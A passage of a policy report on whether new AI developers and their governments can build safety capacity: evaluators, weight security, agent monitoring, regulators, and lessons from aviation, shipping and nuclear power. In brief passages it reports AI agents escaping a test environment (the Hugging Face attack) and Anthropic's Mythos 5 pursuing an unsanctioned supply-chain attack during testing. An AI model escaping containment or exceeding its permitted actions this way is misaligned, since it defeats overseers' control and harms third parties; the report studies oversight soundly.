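Money shouldn't be the main obstacle. Ten evaluators paid $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year. In its report on protecting models from theft, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, and a training run at a high cap would use far more compute than GPT-4 did.

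The supply of experienced safety staff is harder to judge. The United States had only about fifty good nuclear weapons designers in the late 1980s, and eighty at the peak. Experienced AI evaluators may be similarly scarce, since Z.ai reported only about ten safety staff and xAI seems to have no meaningful team. But Anthropic recruited 28 experienced safety researchers for one comparison in its study of automated research. Barkett and colleagues also point to safety researchers who publicly left frontier companies because they thought products were being put ahead of safety, and a newcomer could hire them.

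If evaluators learn mainly from each other, the first few matter most. Suppose each experienced evaluator can train two people at a time, and training takes two years. A team of three then grows to nine after two years and 27 after four. A developer with no experienced evaluators has to hire one before it can train others this way.

### Can a small team buy its tests?

Outsiders can do some of a newcomer's testing. Firms such as Irregular already test models from trailing developers. The Future of Life Institute also credits OpenAI, which has several safety teams of its own, with strong external testing.

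A developer that uses outside testers still needs someone inside the company who can understand their report and knows what to change. Cohen and Levinthal doubt that firms can simply buy absorptive capacity from consultants, because so much of the knowledge they need concerns their own organisation. Outside testers may also finish late, as OpenAI's did, and a developer that relied on them entirely would be unable to detect problems between their visits.

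Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who aren't funded by the companies they evaluate and whose access doesn't depend on a developer's cooperation. A small developer that hires its own testers may get competent advice, but other countries would have less reason to trust the results.

### Keeping the model from thieves

A model's *weights* are its trained parameters. Someone who steals them gets the benefit of the whole training run and can use the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. RAND estimated that the computing needed to run a stolen model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

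RAND interviewed 32 experts about how to secure model weights. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the study identified 38 distinct methods of attack and defined five levels of security. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the study. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 3 organised criminals and disloyal employees, and level 5 a state that has made the developer its top target. In *Security*, an undated talk, the speaker guessed that most frontier companies were just finishing level 2 and moving to level 3. If that's right, newcomers would need only level 2 or 3 security to match the incumbents, which wouldn't stop a determined state.

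Model theft is close to a weakest-link problem, because a thief can choose the developer with the worst security. An open-weight developer can avoid the expense of guarding a model after releasing it, but the release also gives the model to would-be thieves. RAND points out that there is no value in guarding copies of something anyone can download.

Developers also need to protect what their researchers know. This would matter more under a cap, because better algorithms would be one of the main ways to improve a model without more compute. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, apply the five levels to this kind of knowledge:

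- Most organisations could reach levels 1 and 2 quickly with ordinary good practice.
- Level 3 adds formal rules for classifying data, separate networks and a programme to detect insider threats. A normal company can probably manage it.
- Levels 4 and 5 may require isolated, shielded buildings, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel. A company might need government help and years of preparation.

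The stricter levels depend on dividing up information so that few people know the whole. This could make a developer less safe, because Barkett and colleagues found that divisions within organisations can keep warnings from the people with the power to act on them. A new developer would have to protect its secrets while making sure that worrying test results still reached its leaders.

### Watching, responding and stopping

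A developer's own staff use its models before anyone else does, so it has to monitor what its AI agents do inside the company. Software can record the agents' actions and flag suspicious ones, but people have to check what it flags. If agents take a million actions a day and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff get 1,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, checking them takes 83 hours, a full day's work for about ten people, which is roughly the number who work in Z.ai's whole Safety Center.

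Better software would reduce the work, but staff still need time to learn what normal behaviour looks like and the discipline to report small faults. Before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators had become used to handling minor problems informally. Barkett and colleagues write that when a valve stuck open, the combination of faults fell entirely outside the operators' training. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers warn that "detection is not prevention", so whoever sees the alarm also needs a quick way to shut the agents down.

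Incident response is easier to set up. A developer needs someone on call, a tested way to withdraw a model and a list of people to warn, including victims outside the company. The reviewers credited Z.ai with some meaningful systems for this, which suggests a small team can build them. Drills take few resources, but they only cover accidents someone has anticipated.

Someone must also have the power to stop a release. On the night before *Challenger*'s launch, engineers at the company that made its boosters argued against flying because cold weather might affect the seals. After NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled the engineers, who had the right information but could not stop the launch, and recommended going ahead. Barkett and colleagues conclude that safety staff need authority to delay or halt a release, and that managers under pressure to ship should not be able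 to overrule them.

A rule that lets a safety body halt a release without the executives' approval is easy to write, and a newcomer could put it in its founding documents. Yet OpenAI's leaders can overrule their safety advisers, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether any body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of the executives. Both companies have had years to set this up, so they probably don't lack the know-how. Governments can also stop a model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release.

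### What should stay secret?

Some safety information would be dangerous or much less useful if it were public. Detailed test questions about making a pathogen could help an attacker. They could also end up in training data, and a model that answered them from memory would get a score that was a poor measure of its ability. Classified reports on which states are trying to steal models, and how, would lose much of their value if those states read them.

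Officials can't easily take such information back. In 1979, the American government went to court to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, which drew attention to the article and effectively confirmed some of it. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union then found detailed design information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, in a 1956 report declassified by mistake.

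But people can often share a method without sharing the secret. Weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi, who had no security clearance, how they worked in reasonable detail. RAND interviewed six government specialists in information security, among others, and published advice based on what they said. Incumbents could similarly teach a newcomer to design and interpret a biological test without handing over their own questions.

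A newcomer could use the questions themselves by submitting its model to a trusted tester, who would return only the scores. A developer that sees only a bad score doesn't know what to fix. Vetted employees might be allowed to see more, and friendly governments could brief the developer on threats. A firm in an incumbent's country would probably get this help fairly easily. A state project in a rival country might get none, and might not want to send its model abroad.

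### Can newcomers skip the slow parts?

The best objection to this argument is that followers can hire people who have done the work before, as Anthropic did with its founders. Britain also had experienced people, but their knowledge of the bomb was patchy because they hadn't taken part in all of the laboratory's work. If incumbents divide up their information more strictly, people who leave will know less too. Cohen and Levinthal cite research showing that new technical staff take considerable time to fit in, and argue that an expert's colleagues need enough background to understand the expert.

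Hiring from incumbents also weakens their teams, at least for a while, but it could still make the world safer. In the earlier example, halving one careless entrant's risk did more good than halving the risk at all three incumbents.

Followers can also learn from other people's accidents. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, so before a newcomer builds its own test environment, it can study how the agents got out. Later nuclear programmes had a similar advantage, because they knew that a bomb was possible and which designs had worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded. Four countries are known to have followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, and three of them made the step faster than it had.

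A new developer can choose good designs from the start as well. It can plan its offices and networks around strict security, while an incumbent has to change the habits of existing staff. Good equipment doesn't replace people, however. Iraq bought furnaces, high-speed cameras and weapons-related software for its nuclear programme, but it lacked skilled staff and still had no bomb in 1991, some fifteen years after it began. (Israel had also bombed its reactor in 1981.)

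Hiring a few experienced people early therefore looks like the most useful shortcut. The times below are rough judgements for a developer that wants to be careful.

| Part | How quickly a newcomer could acquire it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Written stopping rule | Fast: weeks | It needs a decision by the owners and no specialist staff |
| Incident plan and first drill | Fast: weeks or months | Z.ai reports having both with a small team |
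| Security levels 1 and 2 | Fast: months | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider them ordinary good practice |
| Skilled evaluators | Slow: two years or more | Weapons designers needed five, but AI tests are quicker to repeat |
| Security levels 4 and 5 | Slow: years | They may need special buildings, vetting and government help |
| Effective internal monitoring | Uncertain | Software is quick to install, but OpenAI's agents still escaped |
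| Restricted tests and threat information | Uncertain | Access depends on whether incumbents and governments trust the newcomer |
| A stopping rule that survives commercial pressure | Uncertain | Leading companies have weakened their own pledges to pause |

Level 3 security falls between fast and slow, since an ordinary company can start on it now but has to change how people work.

A follower whose compute grows fivefold a year would close a tenfold gap in about 1.4 years. If it waits until then to hire evaluators or plan secure buildings, it will probably spend its first years at the cap without them.

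## Can the governments of late entrants test and supervise a developer at the cap?

By late 2026, no government had publicly shown that it could test a frontier model thoroughly and then use the results to decide whether the company could release it. Britain had the strongest testers but had given them no power over companies. The European Union had power over companies, but the unit that would use it had only 36 people. The United States held back a model in June, though its testers seem to have had little influence on the decision.

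A late entrant's government would usually start with less than any of these. But it might have only one or two developers to supervise, and it could require them by law to hand over what British testers can only request.

### What one inspection takes

Regulatory capacity has five main parts: legal power, technical staff, computing resources, access to unreleased models and independence from the developer. A government would need all five to inspect a developer's first model at the cap.

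1. Before training starts, the developer tells the agency how much compute it plans to use. A law has to require this, and staff have to check the figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran.
2. The agency demands documents on the developer's tests, security and past incidents. Its staff need enough experience to notice what is missing.
3. The developer gives the agency the trained model before release, including a version without refusals or filters, so that testers can measure its full ability.
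4. The agency tests the model, which takes skilled people and a lot of computing.
5. Officials decide whether the developer may release the model, must fix it first or should pay a fine. They need the independence to keep to that decision when investors or a minister object.

The fourth step can be expensive. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in July that low-budget tests can make a model look less capable than it is, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

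Suppose an agency tests for five kinds of danger, with 40 tasks for each. To be fairly sure of catching an ability that appears in one attempt in ten, it runs every task 30 times, which makes 6,000 runs. It does this for an early version of the model, the final version without safeguards and the final version with them, which brings the total to 18,000. If each run costs $500, which is a guess, the inspection costs $9 million. The US testing centre, CAISI, received $10 million for all of fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

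Testing AI agents also takes more labour than testing chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), says testers used to check only the outcome, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can get that right and still make a huge mistake along the way, so testers have to examine every step. He says there is still no standard process for this.

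Testing can also cause accidents. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute published an inquiry into an incident of its own, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (reaching victims through software they rely on). A new agency would need strong containment before its first serious test. It would also need good security, because a thief could steal an unreleased model from the agency instead of the developer.

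### How four governments compare

| Part | UK: AI Security Institute | EU: AI Office | US: CAISI | China: Cyberspace Administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £66m a year, plus £120m announced in October 2026 | not listed | $10m a year, plus a $10m loan over two years | not listed |
| Staff | over 100 technical staff | 36 in the evaluation unit, plus a panel of 60 outside experts | less than a third of the UK's | not listed |
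| Power over a release | none of its own | can order changes, restrict sales and impose fines | none of its own, but its parent department has used export controls | can withhold registration from public chatbots |
| Access to unreleased models | by agreement with companies | can demand access to models | by agreement with companies | through filings before public launch |
| Tests published | yes, most recently in October 2026 | not listed | stopped in mid-2026 | not listed |

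The UK has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they examined, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But the institute has no direct regulatory powers, and a newcomer could refuse to have its model tested. The 2026 Budget provided £40 million for a separate National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents (Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists the sums).

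Of the four governments, the EU has the strongest publicly visible legal powers written specifically for advanced models. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, 2026, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). It can also restrict a model's sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The enforcement team has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is four for each of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, and fewer than one each if a low cap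 let in forty developers. A panel of 60 independent experts can help, and there is a new tool for whistleblowers (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*).

The AI Office used its powers within a month of receiving them, sending developers formal requests in late August for information about their security, outside testing and monitoring of released models. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more detail on their safety incidents.

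The EU still relies heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the signatories say the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including claims about compute. Enforcing a compute cap would require the same capacity.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a newcomer with turnover below €500 million would risk at most €15 million. That is far less than a training run at a high cap would cost, and a wealthy state could easily pay it. Losing access to European customers would probably hurt the developer more, unless it had been built mainly to serve its own government.

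### The US stopped a model without a clear procedure

On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after a government partner found a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon and reports that Anthropic called the techniques simple and said other public models had similar weaknesses. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, work with officials on future releases and report malicious activity.

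CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the order, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that the agency's work had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between presidential advisers and business leaders. A late entrant's government could probably issue a similar order, since most states can find some legal way to stop a company on their territory. Without good tests, though, it could hold back a fairly safe model and miss a dangerous one.

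CAISI has since become weaker in some ways. It has had no permanent director for months, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped it from publishing model assessments. Its parent agency still released the joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so the ban may not have covered every assessment.

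No federal law fills the gap. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, each promising internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a committee of its board. President Trump called these standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. His administration has not explained how it will monitor them, and they don't cover a new American developer that hasn't signed.

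State laws are stricter. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes state requirements for transparency plans and critical-incident reports, safety audits in Illinois, and a California process for approving AI auditors that became law in October. Congress is considering a FRONTIER Act with similar principles. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres, so federal rules may now be more likely. The president's new Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

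### A low cap could leave some laws with nothing to regulate

Several laws apply their strictest rules only above a certain amount of training compute. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. South Korea's AI Basic Act and California's 2025 law on frontier AI both set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

Under a cap of 5×10^26 FLOP, a new model at the limit would exceed all three thresholds. Under a cap of 10^24, no new model would reach any of them. That might be acceptable at first, because the models would be weaker than those the laws were written for. But if better algorithms make compute 2.5 times as effective each year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would match an early 10^26 model after

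*t* = ln 100 / ln 2.5 ≈ 5.0 years.

The model would still fall below every compute threshold. The EU could designate it as a systemic risk for other reasons, which its law allows. Elsewhere, legislators might have to lower the threshold. If a government copied the 10^26 threshold from South Korea or California, its new law could apply to nobody.

### What the likely hosts would start with

The next table gives the position at about the start of 2026. Some of these governments may have changed their rules since.

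| Country | General law on AI | Public testing body | State's part in building models |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | AI Safety Institute | funds selected companies |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act of 2025, with no penalties | AI Safety Institute | subsidises developers' computing |
| India | none | IndiaAI Safety Institute, a network of research bodies | subsidises computing and selected companies |
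| UAE | none | not listed | a state institute builds the Falcon models |
| Saudi Arabia | none | not listed | the sovereign wealth fund owns the developer Humain |
| Singapore | none | AI Safety Institute, based at a university | funds the SEA-LION models |
| Canada | none | Canadian AI Safety Institute, with C$50m over five years | helps pay for the developer Cohere's computing |

South Korea has the most advanced law. Developers above its threshold must assess and reduce the risks of their models and report to the science ministry. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is negligible next to the cost of a training run at a high cap. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

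Canada's C$50 million works out at C$10 million a year. That could pay for a small team of evaluators, but not for many inspections like the one above. Singapore and Japan have institutes that could grow, though neither country's law gave its institute the power to stop a release.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have the money to build testing agencies quickly, and their rulers could stop a state developer without passing a new law. But they may lack experienced staff. Even the US government struggles to recruit them, because private companies pay much more, as the president's science adviser told Congress in July.

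By mid-2026, Britain's institute had taken less than three years to hire over 100 technical staff from universities, technology companies and the intelligence services. Its annual budget of £66 million is roughly what GPT-4 cost to train, so a state that can pay for a developer at a high cap can also afford testers. But Britain was home to much of Google DeepMind and could recruit people who had led teams at OpenAI. Even a determined government would probably take longer in a country without an established AI industry, so it would need to start building the agency well before its developer reached the cap.

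A country that hosts one developer doesn't need an institute as large as Britain's. Ten or twenty good evaluators might be enough if they had full access to the model and could buy enough computing power. But losing three people from a team of ten could leave it with nobody who understood biological risks, for example.

### Does strong law make developers careful?

Mistral, an EU company, came last in the AI Safety Index, which looks like evidence that EU regulation doesn't ensure good safety practice. The Future of Life Institute calls this a "European dissonance".

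The comparison is weaker than it looks because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could fine anyone under these rules. Mistral's score therefore reflects how it behaved when it had legal duties but faced no immediate penalty for ignoring them.

Comparing companies by home country is also a poor test of the AI Act, because the Act covers any developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If it made all these developers, including Mistral, more careful, the gap between Mistral and the leaders could stay the same.

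Some evidence suggests that the law has had an effect. The Future of Life Institute noted that five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Its reviewers still found that these sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The deadlines may have improved companies' documents without making their models much safer.

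Whether a company signs up to the rules is also an unreliable guide to its safety practices. Mistral signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the law. Meta refused to sign, yet scored four times as high in the index. The code lets companies give their full safety framework to the AI Office and publish only a summary, or sometimes nothing. Mistral could therefore have done safety work that the index's reviewers never saw, but that wouldn't explain its weak results on public safety benchmarks.

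A better test would compare Mistral before and after the AI Office has used its powers for a year. Newcomers would learn more from an early fine or order than from the text of the law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaigning organisation, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. The Commission is also under pressure not to act. When it announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Smaller countries would find such threats harder to resist, especially if they bought their chips from the US.

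### Can a regulator make up for a careless company?

The index's reviewers thought the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' leadership on safety. If so, a late entrant with little interest in safety might still behave acceptably under a strict government.

The scores only partly support the idea that more domestic rules lead to better safety practice. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored higher than xAI, which had fewer rules to follow at home, but DeepSeek scored lower than xAI under the same Chinese rules as the other two. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, where government testing would have to make up for the most missing work.

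One reason may be that China wrote its rules mainly for other dangers. Since 2023, companies offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion have had to assess its security and register it with the authorities. A technical standard from 2024 requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of the questions it should refuse. Most of the risks listed in the standard concern political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and personal rights, so a model could pass and still be good at breaking into computer networks.

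Z.ai is subject to these rules, and its GLM-5.3 model refused none of Irregular's hacking tasks. The registration rules cover services offered to the public in China, so they do little to restrict anyone who downloads the model abroad and runs it there.

Chinese agencies may do more testing in private. They have technical staff and could demand access to any domestic model, so the public evidence isn't enough to judge how well the Chinese state checks for severe risks.

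Relying on the state can also fail because each side leaves the work of finding dangers to the other. The reviewers described leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity". A company might assume that the regulator would find any serious danger, while the regulator relied on tests the company had chosen and run itself. To make up for a company's weak safety practice, the regulator would have to test the model with its own staff and be able to stop its release. A late entrant's government would find that hardest in the first few years, when its developer would probably need the most help.

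### When the state supervises its own developer

A government that owns or funds a developer loses money and prestige when its regulator delays a model. Suppose a release would earn the developer $2 billion but has a 5% chance of causing $60 billion in damage, a tenth of it in the developer's home country. The expected damage is $3 billion worldwide, so the world would be better off without the release, but only $300 million of that expected damage is at home.

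If the developer is private and the government collects a tenth of its earnings in tax, stopping the release costs the government $200 million. That is less than the $300 million in damage it expects at home from a release, so it has a small financial reason to stop it. If the government owns 80% of the developer, stopping the release costs it $1.6 billion, which gives it a strong reason to go ahead. These figures are invented. Even a highly skilled regulator would not remove the government's incentive as owner.

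State ownership has advantages too. A state can order its own company to delay without going to court, and its officials can sit in on internal tests. It may also care less about profit than private investors. These advantages depend on whether worried engineers can reach the people in charge, and whether those people want to hear about a fault in a national project.

In Saudi Arabia, the authority that sets AI policy also built ALLaM, an Arabic language model that now belongs to Humain, a company whose chairman is the crown prince. An inspector who wanted to block a release might have to overrule the most powerful member of the government. In South Korea, the science ministry both funds selected developers and enforces the AI Basic Act, but those developers are private companies and can compete with one another.

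The EU separates the roles of investor and regulator better. France's public investment bank owns a stake in Mistral, while the European Commission supervises the company's models. But the Commission also wants Europe to depend less on American technology, and punishing the leading European developer would not further that goal.

Incumbents' home governments have conflicts of interest as well. The British Budget that gave £120 million to the AI Security Institute put an additional £140 million into a unit that backs British AI companies. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give a new government biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using AI models. The laboratory is separate from the institute, but officials who rely on such gifts may be slower to criticise the companies that give them.

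In the US, CAISI sits in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote economic growth. In April, the White House removed CAISI's newly chosen director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. A regulator without independence can therefore be too harsh on one company as well as too lenient with another. A late entrant's government might approve its national champion's models too easily while using safety rules to keep out foreign competitors.

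A state developer would make these conflicts worse, because the same government would profit from the model, inspect it and perhaps use it for defence. Some protections would cost little: a separate ministry for the testers, a director whom ministers can't dismiss at will, and a legal duty to publish at least a summary of every test. No law firmly guaranteed CAISI any of these protections, and the administration chose to stop its reports.

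## How did newcomers fare in aviation, shipping and nuclear power?

Governments have taken on unfamiliar and dangerous technologies, and some have done it well. The United Arab Emirates had never run a nuclear power station before 2020 and now gets about a quarter of its electricity from one. The Marshall Islands became independent in 1986, yet port inspectors in Europe and Canada detain its ships less often than the average ship. But from 2023 to 2025, the same inspectors detained ships from Cameroon almost a third of the times they inspected them.

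The three industries handle inexperienced states differently. In aviation, auditors assess the regulators; in shipping, inspectors check the ships; and in nuclear power, the aim is to prepare a country before it starts its programme.

### Aviation: auditing the regulators

Each country supervises its own airlines, so the countries they fly to have to rely on its regulator. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, has audited these regulators since 1999. Its auditors ask standard questions in eight areas, including legislation, airworthiness and accident investigation. As Deneys explains in an account of South Africa's audit, a country's score is the percentage of applicable questions for which it has satisfactorily implemented the standard.

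The world average score reached 69% in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. Countries were weakest at fixing known safety problems, keeping enough qualified technical staff and carrying out regular inspections. A government can quickly copy another country's aviation law, but it can't get qualified inspectors that way. Accident investigation also scored badly, at 56% in ICAO's *USOAP REPORT 2022 2024*, so many countries may be poor at learning from their own crashes.

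A determined government can improve its ICAO score quickly. According to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*, the country raised its score from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026 by looking for the causes of its failings and carrying out corrective plans that ICAO had checked. South Africa received a preliminary score of 95.12% the same month.

However, a good score can be out of date or reflect procedures that exist only on paper. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports 20 audit activities in 2025, and the programme covers 187 countries. At that rate, each country would get one about every nine years, and ICAO may set a limit on how old a result can be. It has also trained more than 110 auditors to tell whether people use the written procedures.

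Few countries are true newcomers to aviation, so the closest comparison is between regions with stronger and weaker oversight. These are the 2025 accident rates from the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, as reported by IATA (2026), Cyprus Mail (2026) and UBC's *Global airline safety improves in 2025 despite rise in fatalities*:

| Region | Accidents per million flights |
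|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 0.91 |
| Europe | 1.30 |
| World | 1.32 |
| North America | 1.68 |
| Latin America | 1.77 |
| Africa | 7.86 |

Africa's accident rate was about six times the world's. It is based on only seven accidents, so the fall from 12.13 the year before may be mostly luck, but the five-year average of 9.37 was also over seven times the world's. North America had a higher rate than Asia-Pacific, so the established regions did not always do better.

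These figures can't show how much weak regulation contributes to Africa's accidents. Most of those accidents involved turboprops, and poor runways can make any accident worse. ICAO says that strong oversight helps prevent accidents, but its summary doesn't compare countries' audit scores with their accident records. Even a close match between the two would be hard to interpret, because richer countries tend to have better regulators, newer aircraft and better airports.

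The comparison between individual airlines has a similar weakness. InTravelReport (2026) gives IATA's accident rates as 0.98 per million flights for airlines that have passed IATA's safety audit and 2.55 for the rest. Well-run airlines are more likely to seek and pass the audit, so the audit explains only part of the difference.

The United States adds a commercial penalty. After a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing whether foreign regulators followed ICAO's standards. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* lists eight elements of the assessment, including laws, trained staff, licensing and surveillance. The FAA publishes the result as Category 1 if the regulator meets the standards and Category 2 if it doesn't.

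A bad FAA rating hurts every airline in the country, including the careful ones. When the FAA downgraded Costa Rica after an assessment in October 2018, the country's airlines could keep their existing American routes but not open new ones, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. A good rating lets a country's airlines fly to the United States and sell tickets jointly with American airlines. Bahrain's airlines gained these rights with the country's first rating in 2024. Airlines therefore have a reason to want a competent regulator at home. But the FAA rates only countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to, or share flights with American airlines, so it has no such influence over a purely domestic industry.

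Small countries can also pool their inspectors. ICAO now assesses regional oversight bodies so that governments know which tasks they can safely hand over to them. It started in 2024 with one that serves the East African Community.

### Shipping: inspecting the ships themselves

A merchant ship flies the flag of the country that registers it, and that country is supposed to make sure the ship is safe. An *open registry* accepts ships from owners anywhere and charges them fees. This gives it a reason to be lenient about safety, because it loses those fees if owners move their ships to another flag.

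Ports provide a second check. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), 27 maritime authorities in Europe and Canada inspect foreign ships that call at their ports. They can detain a ship until its owner fixes serious faults, and ban ships they have detained repeatedly. Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) reports 16,474 inspections in 2025, of which 60% revealed faults and 4.18% led to detention.

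The Paris MoU also grades each flag on three years of results. It treats a detention rate of 7% as the most it will tolerate, then allows for luck. If inspectors have examined a flag's ships *N* times and *p* is 0.07, the two limits are

*Np* ± (0.5 + 1.645 √(*Np*(1 − *p*))).

A flag with fewer detentions than the lower limit goes on the White List, and one with more than the upper limit goes on the Black List. The rest go on the Grey List. Inspectors carried out 254 inspections of ships flagged to Comoros and detained ships 59 times. A 7% rate would have meant about 18 detentions, and the upper limit for that many inspections is 25.

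The rates below are calculated from Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026):

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Bahamas | 1,604 | 40 | 2.5% | White |
| United Kingdom | 696 | 19 | 2.7% | White |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| South Korea | 219 | 9 | 4.1% | Grey |
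| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

Opening a ship registry to foreigners doesn't by itself make its ships unsafe. The Bahamas, Malta, the Marshall Islands, Liberia and Panama all run large open registries. The Bahamas has a slightly better safety record than the United Kingdom, an old maritime power, and Malta's is about as good. Palau and Comoros also run open registries, but their safety records are far worse.

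Small states can do well partly because they can hire expertise. A flag state may authorise private companies, called recognised organisations, to survey and certify ships on its behalf, and the best of these work for many flags. A country with few surveyors of its own can therefore supervise ships properly if it chooses a good company. Over three years, in 18,350 inspections of ships certified by DNV, one of the largest of these companies, inspectors blamed only 26 detentions at least partly on DNV's work. For the Bulgarian Register of Shipping, the figure was 11 detentions in 273 inspections.

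Differences between flags also reflect which ships they attract. General cargo ships had a detention rate of 6.8% in 2025 and container ships 2.0%, so a flag with many small cargo ships will look worse than one with modern container ships. Owners of bad ships may also look for a flag with lax checks. Some of Comoros's poor record may therefore come from owners whose ships would be unsafe under any flag. AI developers could choose a country in the same way, and the most careless ones might then gather in a few permissive countries.

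The Paris MoU's grading is harder on flags with few inspections. South Korea has a lower detention rate than Panama but is on the Grey List, because 219 inspections are too few under the formula to rule out luck. The Paris MoU doesn't grade a flag until it has had 30 inspections in three years.

It is hard to tell how much port inspections have improved safety. The Tokyo MoU, a similar group of port authorities in Asia and the Pacific, cites a falling casualty rate that correlates strongly with its detention rate as proof that it is effective, according to World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. But the inspectors are judging their own work, and a correlation doesn't show that inspections caused the fall. In the Paris region, the detention rate is clearly higher than before the pandemic, perhaps because ships have got worse or because inspectors have got better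 at choosing which ones to check.

The system does not catch every substandard ship. Some now pass through the region's coastal waters without calling at a port, so inspectors never board them. Others carry fraudulent certificates or fly the flag of a country that never registered them. These ships may be the most dangerous, and none of them counts toward the detention rate of the flag it should be flying.

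### Nuclear power: preparing before the start

A country can't easily learn nuclear safety by trial and error. In 2007, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes safe and peaceful nuclear technology, published a guide for newcomers called the Milestones approach. It covers first considering nuclear power, preparing for a contract, building the plant and getting ready to run it. The IAEA says the process takes about 10 to 15 years.

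The guide divides the work into 19 issues and makes three bodies responsible for it. The government has overall responsibility for safety, an independent regulator sets and enforces the rules, and the operator must be competent to run the plant. The IAEA also sends teams of experts to review a country's progress at the government's invitation, but the government can ignore their advice.

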